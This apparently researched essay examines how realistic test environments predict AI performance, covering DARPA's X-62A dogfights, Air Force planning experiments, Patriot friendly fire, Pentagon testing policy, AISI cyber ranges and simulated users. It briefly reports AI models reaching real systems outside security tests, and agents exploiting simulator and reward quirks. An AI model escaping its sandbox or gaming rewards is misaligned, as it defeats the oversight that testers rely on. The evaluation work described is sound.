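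The agent was also free to ignore Air Force training rules that the human pilot had spent years learning to obey, such as keeping at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes how the agent exploited this. The 5–0 win was still impressive, but it is weak evidence about how the agent would have done under those rules or with an ordinary radar.

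DARPA then moved to real flight. Agents for this phase taught themselves through what officials described as billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Those simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so agents could make turns that would damage a real aircraft, and the team had to add a rule before flying.

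*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams tested the AI agents before flight, first in software alone and then with hardware connected to the simulation. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Unfortunately, it doesn't describe these differences, which are the most useful thing such a flight can reveal.

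The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Kohler (2024) reports for the Air Force, in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The last flight therefore tested very different software from the first, so the 21 flights are better evidence of fast development than of any one version's reliability.

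In September 2023, the X-62A fought F-16s flown by people. It began with defensive manoeuvres and built up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. The Air Force classified the results, so outsiders cannot compare them with the AI's 5–0 score in the 2020 tournament. But the commandant of the Test Pilot School told The Debrief that the agents had not violated the training rules. That is a clear advance on the tournament, where the AI gained part of its advantage by ignoring those rules.

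Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout. They switched between agents in flight and could disconnect the AI using a method that did not depend on it. Kohler reports that they never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, and DARPA's programme manager said the same of the earlier flights.

This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If pilots never take over in 21 flights of the same software, the true rate of necessary takeovers could still be as high as 13% per flight, at the 95% confidence level. The software in these flights also kept changing. The safety pilots probably helped most by making the flights possible, because their presence let the team try agents it did not yet fully trust.

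### What the later flights added

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin studied the step from simulation to flight more closely. According to Aerospace America, engineers trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. An agent that can handle many slightly inaccurate versions of an aircraft may also handle the real one, if the real aircraft's behavior falls within the simulated range. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulations, and at least five flew during about half a dozen live flights.

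The AI agents flew a real jet with a crew aboard, but the missiles were simulated. Most of the agents' manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but one agent went left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. James Wang, a flight test engineer in the front seat, called one flight "extremely nauseating". A ground simulator can display such a manoeuvre, but it cannot make anyone float. That physical effect would matter a lot to a pilot supervising the AI, though it would hardly matter on an uncrewed aircraft.

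The participants agreed that the agents had successfully transferred from simulation to real flight. They did not aim to measure how often the AI would survive, and in some scenarios no agent could have evaded the missile. The project is therefore better evidence of whether simulated training carries over to a real aircraft than of combat performance.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* noted in 2025 that the X-62A tests did not include real sensors, uncooperative opponents or enemy interference. The HAVE HEAT flights in April 2026 began to address the lack of real sensors. An agent used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* gives Lockheed Martin's count of 27 AI-controlled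 intercepts of a T-38 in eight flights. These flights are much better evidence about sensing than a test in which the agent is given its target's position, though a friendly trainer jet is presumably easier to find than an enemy trying to hide.

Other X-62A flights tested software that limits what the aircraft can do, whoever is flying it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that this software completed all 14 of its planned tests, including some in which pilots tried to break the limits. Human pilots are useful for these tests because they can try things that a well-behaved AI might not, but another agent could still find a weakness that the pilots missed.

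### Planning aids and human staffs

Unlike an AI pilot, which has to act on its own, a planning aid only has to produce something that human staff can use. The US Air Force tested such aids in a 2025 series of experiments called DASH. Software teams built tools that suggested plans for problems such as striking a set of targets, and military staff solved the same sorts of problems with their usual methods.

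In the second experiment, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per minute. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all the AI's plans would have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools.

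The U.S. Air Force's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive and describes the software's accuracy as on par with that of the human staff. Both accounts can be right, because people make unusable plans too. The release also says that one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This suggests that the tools could improve quickly, but the higher figure is a prediction, since the experiment did not test the adjusted version.

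Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 plans for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of the plans were valid, staff would still have to find about 90 invalid ones for each problem. They could ask the tool for fewer plans, but its extra speed would then be less useful. Once a machine can write plans in seconds, the time people need to check them matters much more than the time needed to write them.

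The third experiment took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, with operators from the United States, Canada and the UK. Six companies and one Air Force team provided tools. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship, and participants had about 20 pages of background to read beforehand. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives the Air Force's main results:

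| | Time to produce plans | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| AI tools | Under 1 minute | 97% for the best tool |

The 97% comes from comparing the best AI planning tool with typical human performance, so it does not show how well such tools perform in general. Henley gives no percentages for the other tools. Even if all the tools were equally good, the luckiest would score above average.

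The conditions also suited the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, told Breaking Defense that the winning company had reformatted the briefing's spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its algorithm could use them (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). The human staff faced deliberately unfamiliar problems under heavy time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, and one participant with two years' training had no experience with electronic warfare.

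Real battles are also unfamiliar and stressful, and a tool that retains all 20 pages has an advantage in them. But the experiment used unclassified approximations of military data, and the simulation did not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. That gap is serious because the tools' errors in an earlier experiment involved the weather.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that suggesting plans was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The experiment is good evidence that AI can help a staff start planning faster. A further comparison would be needed to show whether staff who use the tools finish with better plans, because someone still has to choose among the suggestions and complete the other 12 steps.

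### The Patriot losses of 2003

Human review, the usual safeguard against a fast machine's errors, can give little protection when the machine, its crew and the systems around them all have weaknesses. This happened with US Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

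Patriot used conventional software, not modern AI. Its computer classified approaching objects by how they flew and recommended what to do. The British inquiry found that the system had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad.

Two other safeguards failed. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that identifies them by answering a coded radio signal, but the battery received no valid answer from the Tornado. The inquiry thought the aircraft's equipment had probably lost power. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained mainly to recognise generic threats and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Missing communications equipment also limited their contact with the wider air defence network.

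In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles in the war but identified three shortcomings behind its friendly-fire problems. The identification equipment performed poorly, air defence units did not share a reliable picture of the sky, and Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software.

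Each weakness made the others more dangerous. A crew that trusts its software needs good identification signals, and a crew without those signals needs information from other units. Testing the missile against targets would have shown that it could hit them, but not how these weaknesses combined.

The mix of aircraft and missiles also mattered. Patriot's automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, which might overwhelm a slow crew. But in 2003, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If a system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would do so about four times in such a war. A test made up mostly of incoming missiles could easily fail to reveal an error that rare.

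The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. This seems right for a war like that one, but it would slow the response to a heavy missile attack, so a realistic test would need to include both situations. Realistic tests also help only if somebody acts on the results. The board noted that the identification equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had managed to get it fixed.

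### The dispute over speed and independent testing

In the United States, an office created by Congress in 1983 oversees operational testing independently of the officials who buy weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the change to save more than $300 million a year.

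In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy memorandum calling for much faster adoption of AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the memorandum created a board that could waive requirements not set by law, including some on testing, and required the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. The department argued in the memorandum that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding AI that is not perfectly aligned.

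The armed forces have good reasons to move quickly. If a test takes a year, the developer has probably replaced the model by the time the results arrive. The third DASH experiment used stand-in data partly because approving new software for classified networks might have taken months, so slow procedures made the test less realistic. People who use a tool every day also find problems that testers would not think of. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the policy but agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago.

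Engineers can change an AI system quickly without being reckless. They could replace the AI on the X-62A aircraft within minutes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and fly again within hours. Safety pilots were aboard, and the flights followed years of simulation.

Learning in use also depends on people noticing the AI's mistakes. A planner may spot that an aircraft lacks the fuel to reach its target. But if an AI leaves the best option off a list of targets, or puts a harmless building on it, the staff may not find out until much later, if ever. They also see only the results of the plans they chose. An independent test can use cases with known answers and run the rejected plans in simulation, which a unit at war is unlikely to do.

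Independent testing matters because developers want their product to succeed, and the officials who bought it usually do too. Even if they are honest, they may choose favourable conditions. In DASH, one company prepared the data carefully, which was legitimate, but a buyer would still want to know how the company's tool performs on less carefully prepared data.

Kane and Chaudhry object that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI more than its ability to evaluate it. In May 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of companies allowed to supply leading AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight. A presidential memorandum in June named assurance as one of four priorities but assigned no office or money to it. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. That delay weakens the claim that removing barriers would be enough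 to deliver the systems quickly, though it does not show that the systems are bad.

Much of the dispute would disappear if testing became faster. GAO recommended that testers join programmes early, test repeatedly during development and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because a crash that kills nobody is a different kind of risk. Neither proposal requires the armed forces to field a system before testing it.

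The cut to the test office is harder to justify on these grounds. Three months earlier, the department's own guidebook had concluded that AI systems need more test resources and more frequent tests than traditional systems because their behaviour changes so often. A smaller office could perhaps keep up if it dropped unnecessary paperwork and automated more of its work. But a policy of adopting new models within a month adds to the workload, while the cut leaves fewer testers to handle it.

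The Department of War's *Agent Network*, launched in June 2026, will put these policies into practice. Its AI agents are supposed to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues report that the announcement promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The 2024 manual on operational testing of AI does not apply to the agents if they run on language models, as most current agents do.

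Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot support a broad claim that such a system will work as intended. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature, for example that the system works within a clearly limited mission, obeys rules enforced while it runs, and varies between runs by a known amount. They also propose that each claim expire under stated conditions and that someone be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For Agent Network, testers might measure how often it suggests usable routes for tanker aircraft with a particular model and set of data feeds. They would need to check that result again whenever the model or the feeds changed, and under the 30-day policy the model could change several times a year.

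## Cyber ranges for testing AI

In cybersecurity, a connected test environment can consist largely of real parts. Testers can rebuild a company's computer network from the same software that real companies use, let an AI attack it, and reset it afterwards. The opponents an AI would face are harder to reproduce than the machines, and many tests leave them out.

### From one exercise to a whole network

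A *capture-the-flag task* is a self-contained hacking exercise that a person or an AI solves by finding a hidden piece of data, the flag. The target computer responds to commands, but nobody notices the intruder or tries to stop it. Each task also tests only a few skills.

A *cyber range* is a closed network of many machines, built for security exercises and tests. The UK's AISI built one called The Last Ones, which represents a small company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to steal protected data from an internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which let testers see how far a failed run got. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

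The steps depend on each other, so small failure rates compound. If a single failure ended the run, a system with a 96% success rate on each of the 32 steps would finish about 27% of runs, and one with a 99% rate would finish about 72%. Real agents can go back and try again, but the example helps explain how a small gain in reliability at each step can look like a sudden leap.

A range can also include ordinary users, usually simulated by software. They matter most in tests of a defender, because if nobody needs the network, the defender can cut every connection without disrupting anyone's work.

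An attacker that tries everything loses only time in an unmonitored range, but may set off an alarm in a monitored one. If people or AI agents respond, they can lock accounts and disconnect machines, which changes the network during the attack. An attacker that only repeats a plan that worked before may then fail.

Testers also have to seal the range off from the outside world, because models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

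### The AI Security Institute's results

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded at 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any of these a year earlier. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

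In May, AISI's follow-up, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
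| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5's result was 2 of 10 when Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) covered it in early May and 3 of 10 in AISI's later post, a difference that doesn't matter in practice. Even Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 successes could be chance, although the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

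Cooling Tower focuses on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview failed there, but it got stuck in the parts of the network with ordinary office systems, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A system that fails early in a long chain never reaches the later steps, so the test doesn't measure how well it would do on them.

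AISI also said its ranges were easier targets than many real networks because they had no active defenders, little of the security software that companies often install, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

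### Zero Energy

AISI designed Zero Energy to be harder than its earlier ranges. Those contained a weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

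GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its two successors solved the range in every completed run. AISI's chief executive had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

This is strong evidence of progress because the models had to find a way in that nobody had prepared for them. For this network and set-up, twelve successes in twelve runs rule out a true success rate below about 78% at the 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Astra's 11 of 11 is slightly weaker evidence because it counts only completed runs. If any other runs stopped because the model was stuck, that figure overstates the model's success rate.

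Success rates on the range no longer distinguish the two newest models, but solution times still do. GPT-6 Astra's median solution time was 42.6 hours, compared with 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

However, the range still had no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The error makes its times harder to interpret. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do for hackers. The results therefore apply to someone using the model without those safeguards. They are suitable for measuring the model's ability, but not for estimating what an ordinary customer could do with it.

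Zero Energy reduced one of the weaknesses AISI listed in April, the lack of security controls. It did not show how well the models would do against people trying to stop them.

### Too low and too high

An isolated task can understate an AI's ability by leaving out tools and time. On its short tasks, AISI gives models a limited token budget and simple agent software so that it can compare models from different years. Without the token limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. In RAND's tests, an agent quickly solved hacking challenges that had defeated most people using chatbots, which also suggests that the surrounding tools can matter a great deal.

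A capture-the-flag task can overstate an AI system's ability because it leaves out defenders. An attack that succeeds after 20 easily detected failures still counts as a success, but defenders at a well-monitored company might have stopped it after the first failure.

These errors do not reliably cancel out. A model given too little time might look harmless when it is not, while a model given unlimited time and no defenders to face might look able to break into anything. The size of the second error also depends on how well the real target is defended. AISI repeated in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for raising alarms, but a company with poor monitoring lacks much the same protections.

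AISI has also run agents on a staging copy of its own systems, with the same detection and defences as the real ones. All the models found problems worth fixing, and one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity. Adding that product to a range would have made the range more realistic but no harder.

### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

The Last Ones mainly measures whether the attacker reached the goal, but it also records milestones along the way. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead provides a large set of tasks that testers can make easier in stages. One part contains 110 security flaws in 15 real web applications. The other covers what happens after an attacker gets in, using eight networks with 156 internal machines in total. Some machines and services have no flaws, so an attacker can waste time on them. Some networks also have decoys,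 security software or an operator who reacts to suspicious behaviour.

Liu and colleagues tested six systems, each a model with its own agent software, using matched instructions and the same step limit. A separate program checked whether each reported success was real, and the testers reset the environment between runs. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the later-stage tasks.

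These results come from the hardest level, where the system gets only the address of its target. At the easier levels, it also gets hints. For web tasks, the first hint lists the pages with flaws and the second gives the type of flaw. For the later stage, the hints describe the network's layout and then some of its known weaknesses.

With more concrete hints, the best system's success rate doubled to 33.0% on web tasks and rose to 46.3% on later-stage tasks. Not knowing where to look was a large part of the difficulty, particularly on web tasks. But most tasks remained unsolved even with the hints, so better searching alone would not have been enough. Testing at only one hint level could not have separated failures to find where to look from failures that remained with the hints.

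The score also misses some of what the systems did. It counts only the flaws that Liu and colleagues listed for the benchmark, but the systems found other genuine flaws, including previously unknown ones in popular software. These would be useful to a real attacker. However, the systems were inconsistent from run to run, set off decoys and often left signs that would have warned a defender.

GPT-5.5's results vary widely across tests. It solved five of AISI's six longest isolated tasks on every attempt, finished AISI's range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and solved fewer than one in six of the web tasks. These results can all be accurate because the range starts the attacker inside a network with a planted route, while the web tasks require it to search a real application from outside. The limits and agent software also differ, so the results don't show that realism explains the whole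 gap.

Because *AGENTCYBERRANGE* is public, other laboratories can repeat its tests and find its mistakes. But developers may also train future models on its tasks, deliberately or not. AISI can keep a range's details private, but outsiders must then rely more on AISI's account of what the range contains.

### Adding an AI defender

A range is much more realistic if someone defends it, but a team of human defenders is hard to assemble for every run and will not behave the same way twice. Some researchers use AI agents instead, creating what they call a *dynamic cyber range*, in which AI attackers and defenders act at the same time.

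In April 2026, one group compared the same AI attacker with and without such defenders on ranges of increasing realism. The defenders strengthened the machines' security, watched for intrusions and responded to them. They cut the attacker's success rate to between 0 and 55%, depending on the set-up, and stopped it completely in several. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, instead describes a reduction *by* 0 to 55%. That would mean the defenders sometimes made no difference and never stopped the attacker completely, which does not fit the original results.

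The comparison changes one part of the environment and keeps the attacker the same, so it measures how much a particular defender helps on a particular network. The test also stays hard for longer, because developers can use a better model on both sides. But upgrading both sides makes progress difficult to track. If both improve equally, the attacker's success rate may stay the same while its ability grows a great deal. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping an old defender as a fixed reference.

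The follow-up consisted of 20 runs. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender was either the same model or a smaller one specialised in security. Each combination ran once on a company network and once on a military one. The defender had 30 minutes to strengthen the network before the attacker started, and each run ended about six hours after the defender had started.

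The attacker compromised the company network in all 10 runs, taking over 2 to 12 machines each time. On the military network, all 10 runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The choice of hacking group or defender did not change this overall pattern.

In the 20 runs, the attacker might have failed to take the whole military network even if the defender had done nothing. It had about five and a half hours, but in the earlier work an attacker with no opponent had needed about 48 hours to compromise a military range fully, compared with 4 hours for a company one.

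Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of promising options and were repeating themselves well before the end. The repetition is reasonable evidence that they were stuck, but an attacker may be stuck for long periods and still succeed after 48 hours. Running the same attacker on the military network for the same length of time without a defender would separate the defender's effect from the network's.

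### What two networks can show

If someone averaged the 20 runs, they would report a 50% success rate for the attacker, which describes neither network. The average also looks more precise than it is. Suppose testers run *m* attacks on each of *k* networks chosen at random. The variance of the average success rate is

τ²/*k* + σ²/(*km*),

where τ² measures how much the networks differ from each other and σ² measures how much runs on the same network differ. More runs reduce only the second term. In this study, runs on the same network always ended the same way, so the second term was already close to zero. Another hundred attacks on the same two networks would have added almost nothing to what the study showed about networks in general.

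On that question, there are effectively two observations, one network that fell and one that did not. They were not a random sample of all networks, since one supplier provided both. Even if they had been, the share of networks that would fall could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

The outcomes split by network under every combination of attacker profile and defender, so the network evidently mattered more than either of them in this experiment. But the two networks differed in many ways, and the study cannot show which difference was responsible. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attackers exploited the same weakness in the defenders' own software. Those eight defeats might have depended on a single design decision, and an obvious next test would be to remove that weakness.

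Real organisations can also differ in ways that a single measure misses. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks by the US government's cybersecurity agency on two organisations. The human attackers gained extensive control at both, although one organisation's security team had detected and contained the initial intrusion and the other had detected nothing. A test that recorded only the final outcome would have rated the two organisations the same.

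A tester with only a few ranges can still compare two models on the same range, or the same model before and after a change. Estimating how many real companies a model could break into is much harder and requires many networks that resemble those companies. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, so it used its larger collection of isolated tasks, not the ranges, to estimate its trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This seems sensible, even though each of those tasks is less realistic than a range.

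### Testing the defenders

Defensive AI has the same problem with isolated tests. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew which ones each system missed. With naturally occurring flaws, nobody can count the ones that remain undiscovered. The contest demonstrated automated repair, but a company also needs its software to keep working during an attack.

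*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 23 matches between AI teams. Each team had one agent defending its own machine and another attacking the other team's identical machine. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services stopped working. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model.

| Result | Share of the 46 team entries |
|---|---|
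| Attacker gained access to the other machine | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 15.2% |

The defenders' success rate would have been more than twice as high if the test had counted only repairs and not also required working services. Even the strictest figure overstates the defenders' skill, because it includes matches in which the attacker simply failed to find a way in.

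The matches were meant to test whether AI is better at attack or defence. In the first comparison, the defenders had a statistically significant advantage, 54.3% to 28.3%, but it disappeared once they had to keep their services running. The defenders also began with full control of their machines, while the attackers began with only an address, and repairing one flaw is a different achievement from breaking in. The matches are therefore better evidence of how much the definition of success matters than of which side AI favours.

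Martin reports that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, warned in September 2026 that real defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A range can leave out this limit if it lets the defending agent change anything. In the 20-run study, the defender spent its first half-hour changing passwords, adding firewall rules and reviewing services. In many companies, an employee would first have to check that these changes would not lock out customers or stop the payroll. A designer could simulate this constraint by making the agent wait for approval, or by including simulated staff who complain when their systems stop working.

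### From simulator to emulated network

Some defensive agents learn by reinforcement learning and need far more practice than a range of real machines can easily provide. Developers therefore usually train them in a simulator that represents each machine by a few facts, such as whether an intruder has been detected on it. Agents can practise much faster in a simulator, but they may fail when moved to an emulated network, where real software runs on virtual machines.

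*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice on this problem from a workshop of 25 specialists. It divides the gap between simulator and reality into two parts: how well the simulator copies the machines, users and attackers, and how it translates a messy network into the observations, actions and rewards that the agent learns from.

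A defensive agent may learn to rely on quirks of the simulator, as may an AI pilot that practises against simulated missiles. If the simulated attacker always follows a fixed plan, the agent may learn to block that plan and little else. If the simulation has no ordinary users, the agent may learn to protect the network by making it unusable. Training rewards these behaviours because they work in the simulator, so the agent's score there doesn't reveal the problem.

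The translation can cause problems even when the simulated machines are accurate. In a typical simulator, the agent takes one action, sees the result and takes the next. On a real network, hundreds of processes run at once, and messages arrive late or in the wrong order. Suppose restoring a machine takes one turn in the simulator but 20 minutes on the emulated network. An agent that learned to restore machines one after another might still be restoring the first when the attacker reaches the fifth.

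Rewards simplify things too. Hicks and colleagues give an example in which the agent loses 2 points when an attacker compromises a machine and 1 point for restoring one, and gains 0.1 for leaving things alone. If each decision stood by itself, and *p* were the probability that failing to restore a machine would lead to a compromise, restoring it would be better when

−1 > 0.1 − 2*p*,

or when *p* is above 55%. This rule treats a spare laptop and a hospital's patient records system in the same way. An agent could follow it perfectly and still make decisions that no hospital would accept.

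The paper mainly reports the experience of people who build these environments, so it is good evidence of what can go wrong but does not show how much performance a typical agent loses when it moves from a simulated network to an emulated one. A tester could measure that loss by running the same trained agent in both environments, against the same attacker and with the same goals. If the agent did worse on the emulated network, the tester could then make the simulation's timing, users or attacker more realistic, one at a time, to find the cause.

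Hicks and colleagues advise developers to start with a small version of the problem and check it against emulated or real software. The check should cover what the agent sees, whether its actions are possible, how the network changes afterwards and whether the rewards match real success. Starting with a complicated simulator is risky because developers can spend a lot of effort on details the agent does not need and still get the important ones wrong.

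## How to show that a test environment predicts real outcomes

To find out whether a test environment predicts real outcomes, testers eventually have to compare its results with real outcomes. It is encouraging when a defensive agent works both in a simulator and on an emulated network, but both are artificial, and the designers may have made the same mistake in each.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

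*Verification* checks that developers built the environment as specified. *Validation* checks that it is accurate enough for a particular use. *Accreditation* is an official decision to accept it for that use.

Suppose an airline builds a simulated customer to test its booking agent, and the specification requires one caller in five to have lost the booking reference. The developers can verify the simulated customer by counting how many simulated calls involve a lost reference. To validate it, they need recordings of real calls. If those recordings showed that half of all callers had lost the reference, the simulated customer would pass verification but fail validation, because the specification was wrong. The airline's head of customer service might still accredit it for checking refund calculations, where the reference hardly matters, but not for estimating how many calls the agent can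 handle alone.

Validation always requires data from outside the test environment, whereas verification requires only the environment and its specification. Asking experts whether a simulation looks realistic is a weaker substitute for outside data, since the experts may share the designers' assumptions. The data should also not have been used to develop the simulation. If developers adjust a simulated customer until it matches a set of real conversations, that match doesn't show how well it would match others. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* therefore recommends improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and evaluating it with another.

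A successful validation applies only to the use it was meant for, because the comparison covers particular conditions and versions, and because how accurate the simulation needs to be depends on the decision. If the airline requires a 90% success rate, an error of five percentage points wouldn't affect its decision about an agent that reaches 40% in simulation, but it could change the decision about one that reaches 88%.

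### Rates, rankings and kinds of failure

A test environment may predict how often a system will succeed, which of several systems will do best, or how a system will fail. It can be good at one of these and bad at another. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Success with real customers | Success with simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 67% |
| Agent B | 66% | 69% |
| Average | 68% | 68% |

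The simulator's scores are only three points off for each agent and exactly right on average, but an airline that relied on them would buy the worse agent. This could happen if agent A is better at getting information out of vague customers and the simulated customers are never vague.

Call the simulator's errors for the two agents *e*(A) and *e*(B). Then

simulated gap = real gap + *e*(A) − *e*(B).

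Suppose two agents have real success rates of 70% and 66%. If a simulator underestimates the first by 3 points and overestimates the second by 3 points, it shows 67% and 69%, which reverses the ranking. An error that affects both agents equally leaves the ranking unchanged. A simulator that overestimates both by 15 points would show 85% and 81%, which ranks the agents correctly but estimates their success rates badly. The ranking is correct whenever each error is smaller than half the real gap, so small errors matter most when the systems are close.

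A test environment can correctly predict how often agents fail and how they rank, even if they fail for different reasons in real use. If an agent fails in simulation because it miscalculates refunds, but fails in reality because customers misunderstand its questions, a developer who works through the simulated failures will fix the refund calculations and leave the questions unclear.

### Simulated users and real ones

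In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, 451 people from the United States replaced τ-bench's simulated customer, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers made the agent look better than people did, and they were much more polite. GPT-4o used a word such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they politely suggested something else, while one human customer just repeated that it was the wrong reservation.

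This forgiving behaviour plausibly caused the higher success rates, though the study did not test this by changing one behaviour at a time. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but this was apparently because those models were bad at following the task instructions.

The study combines its comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

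index = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6.

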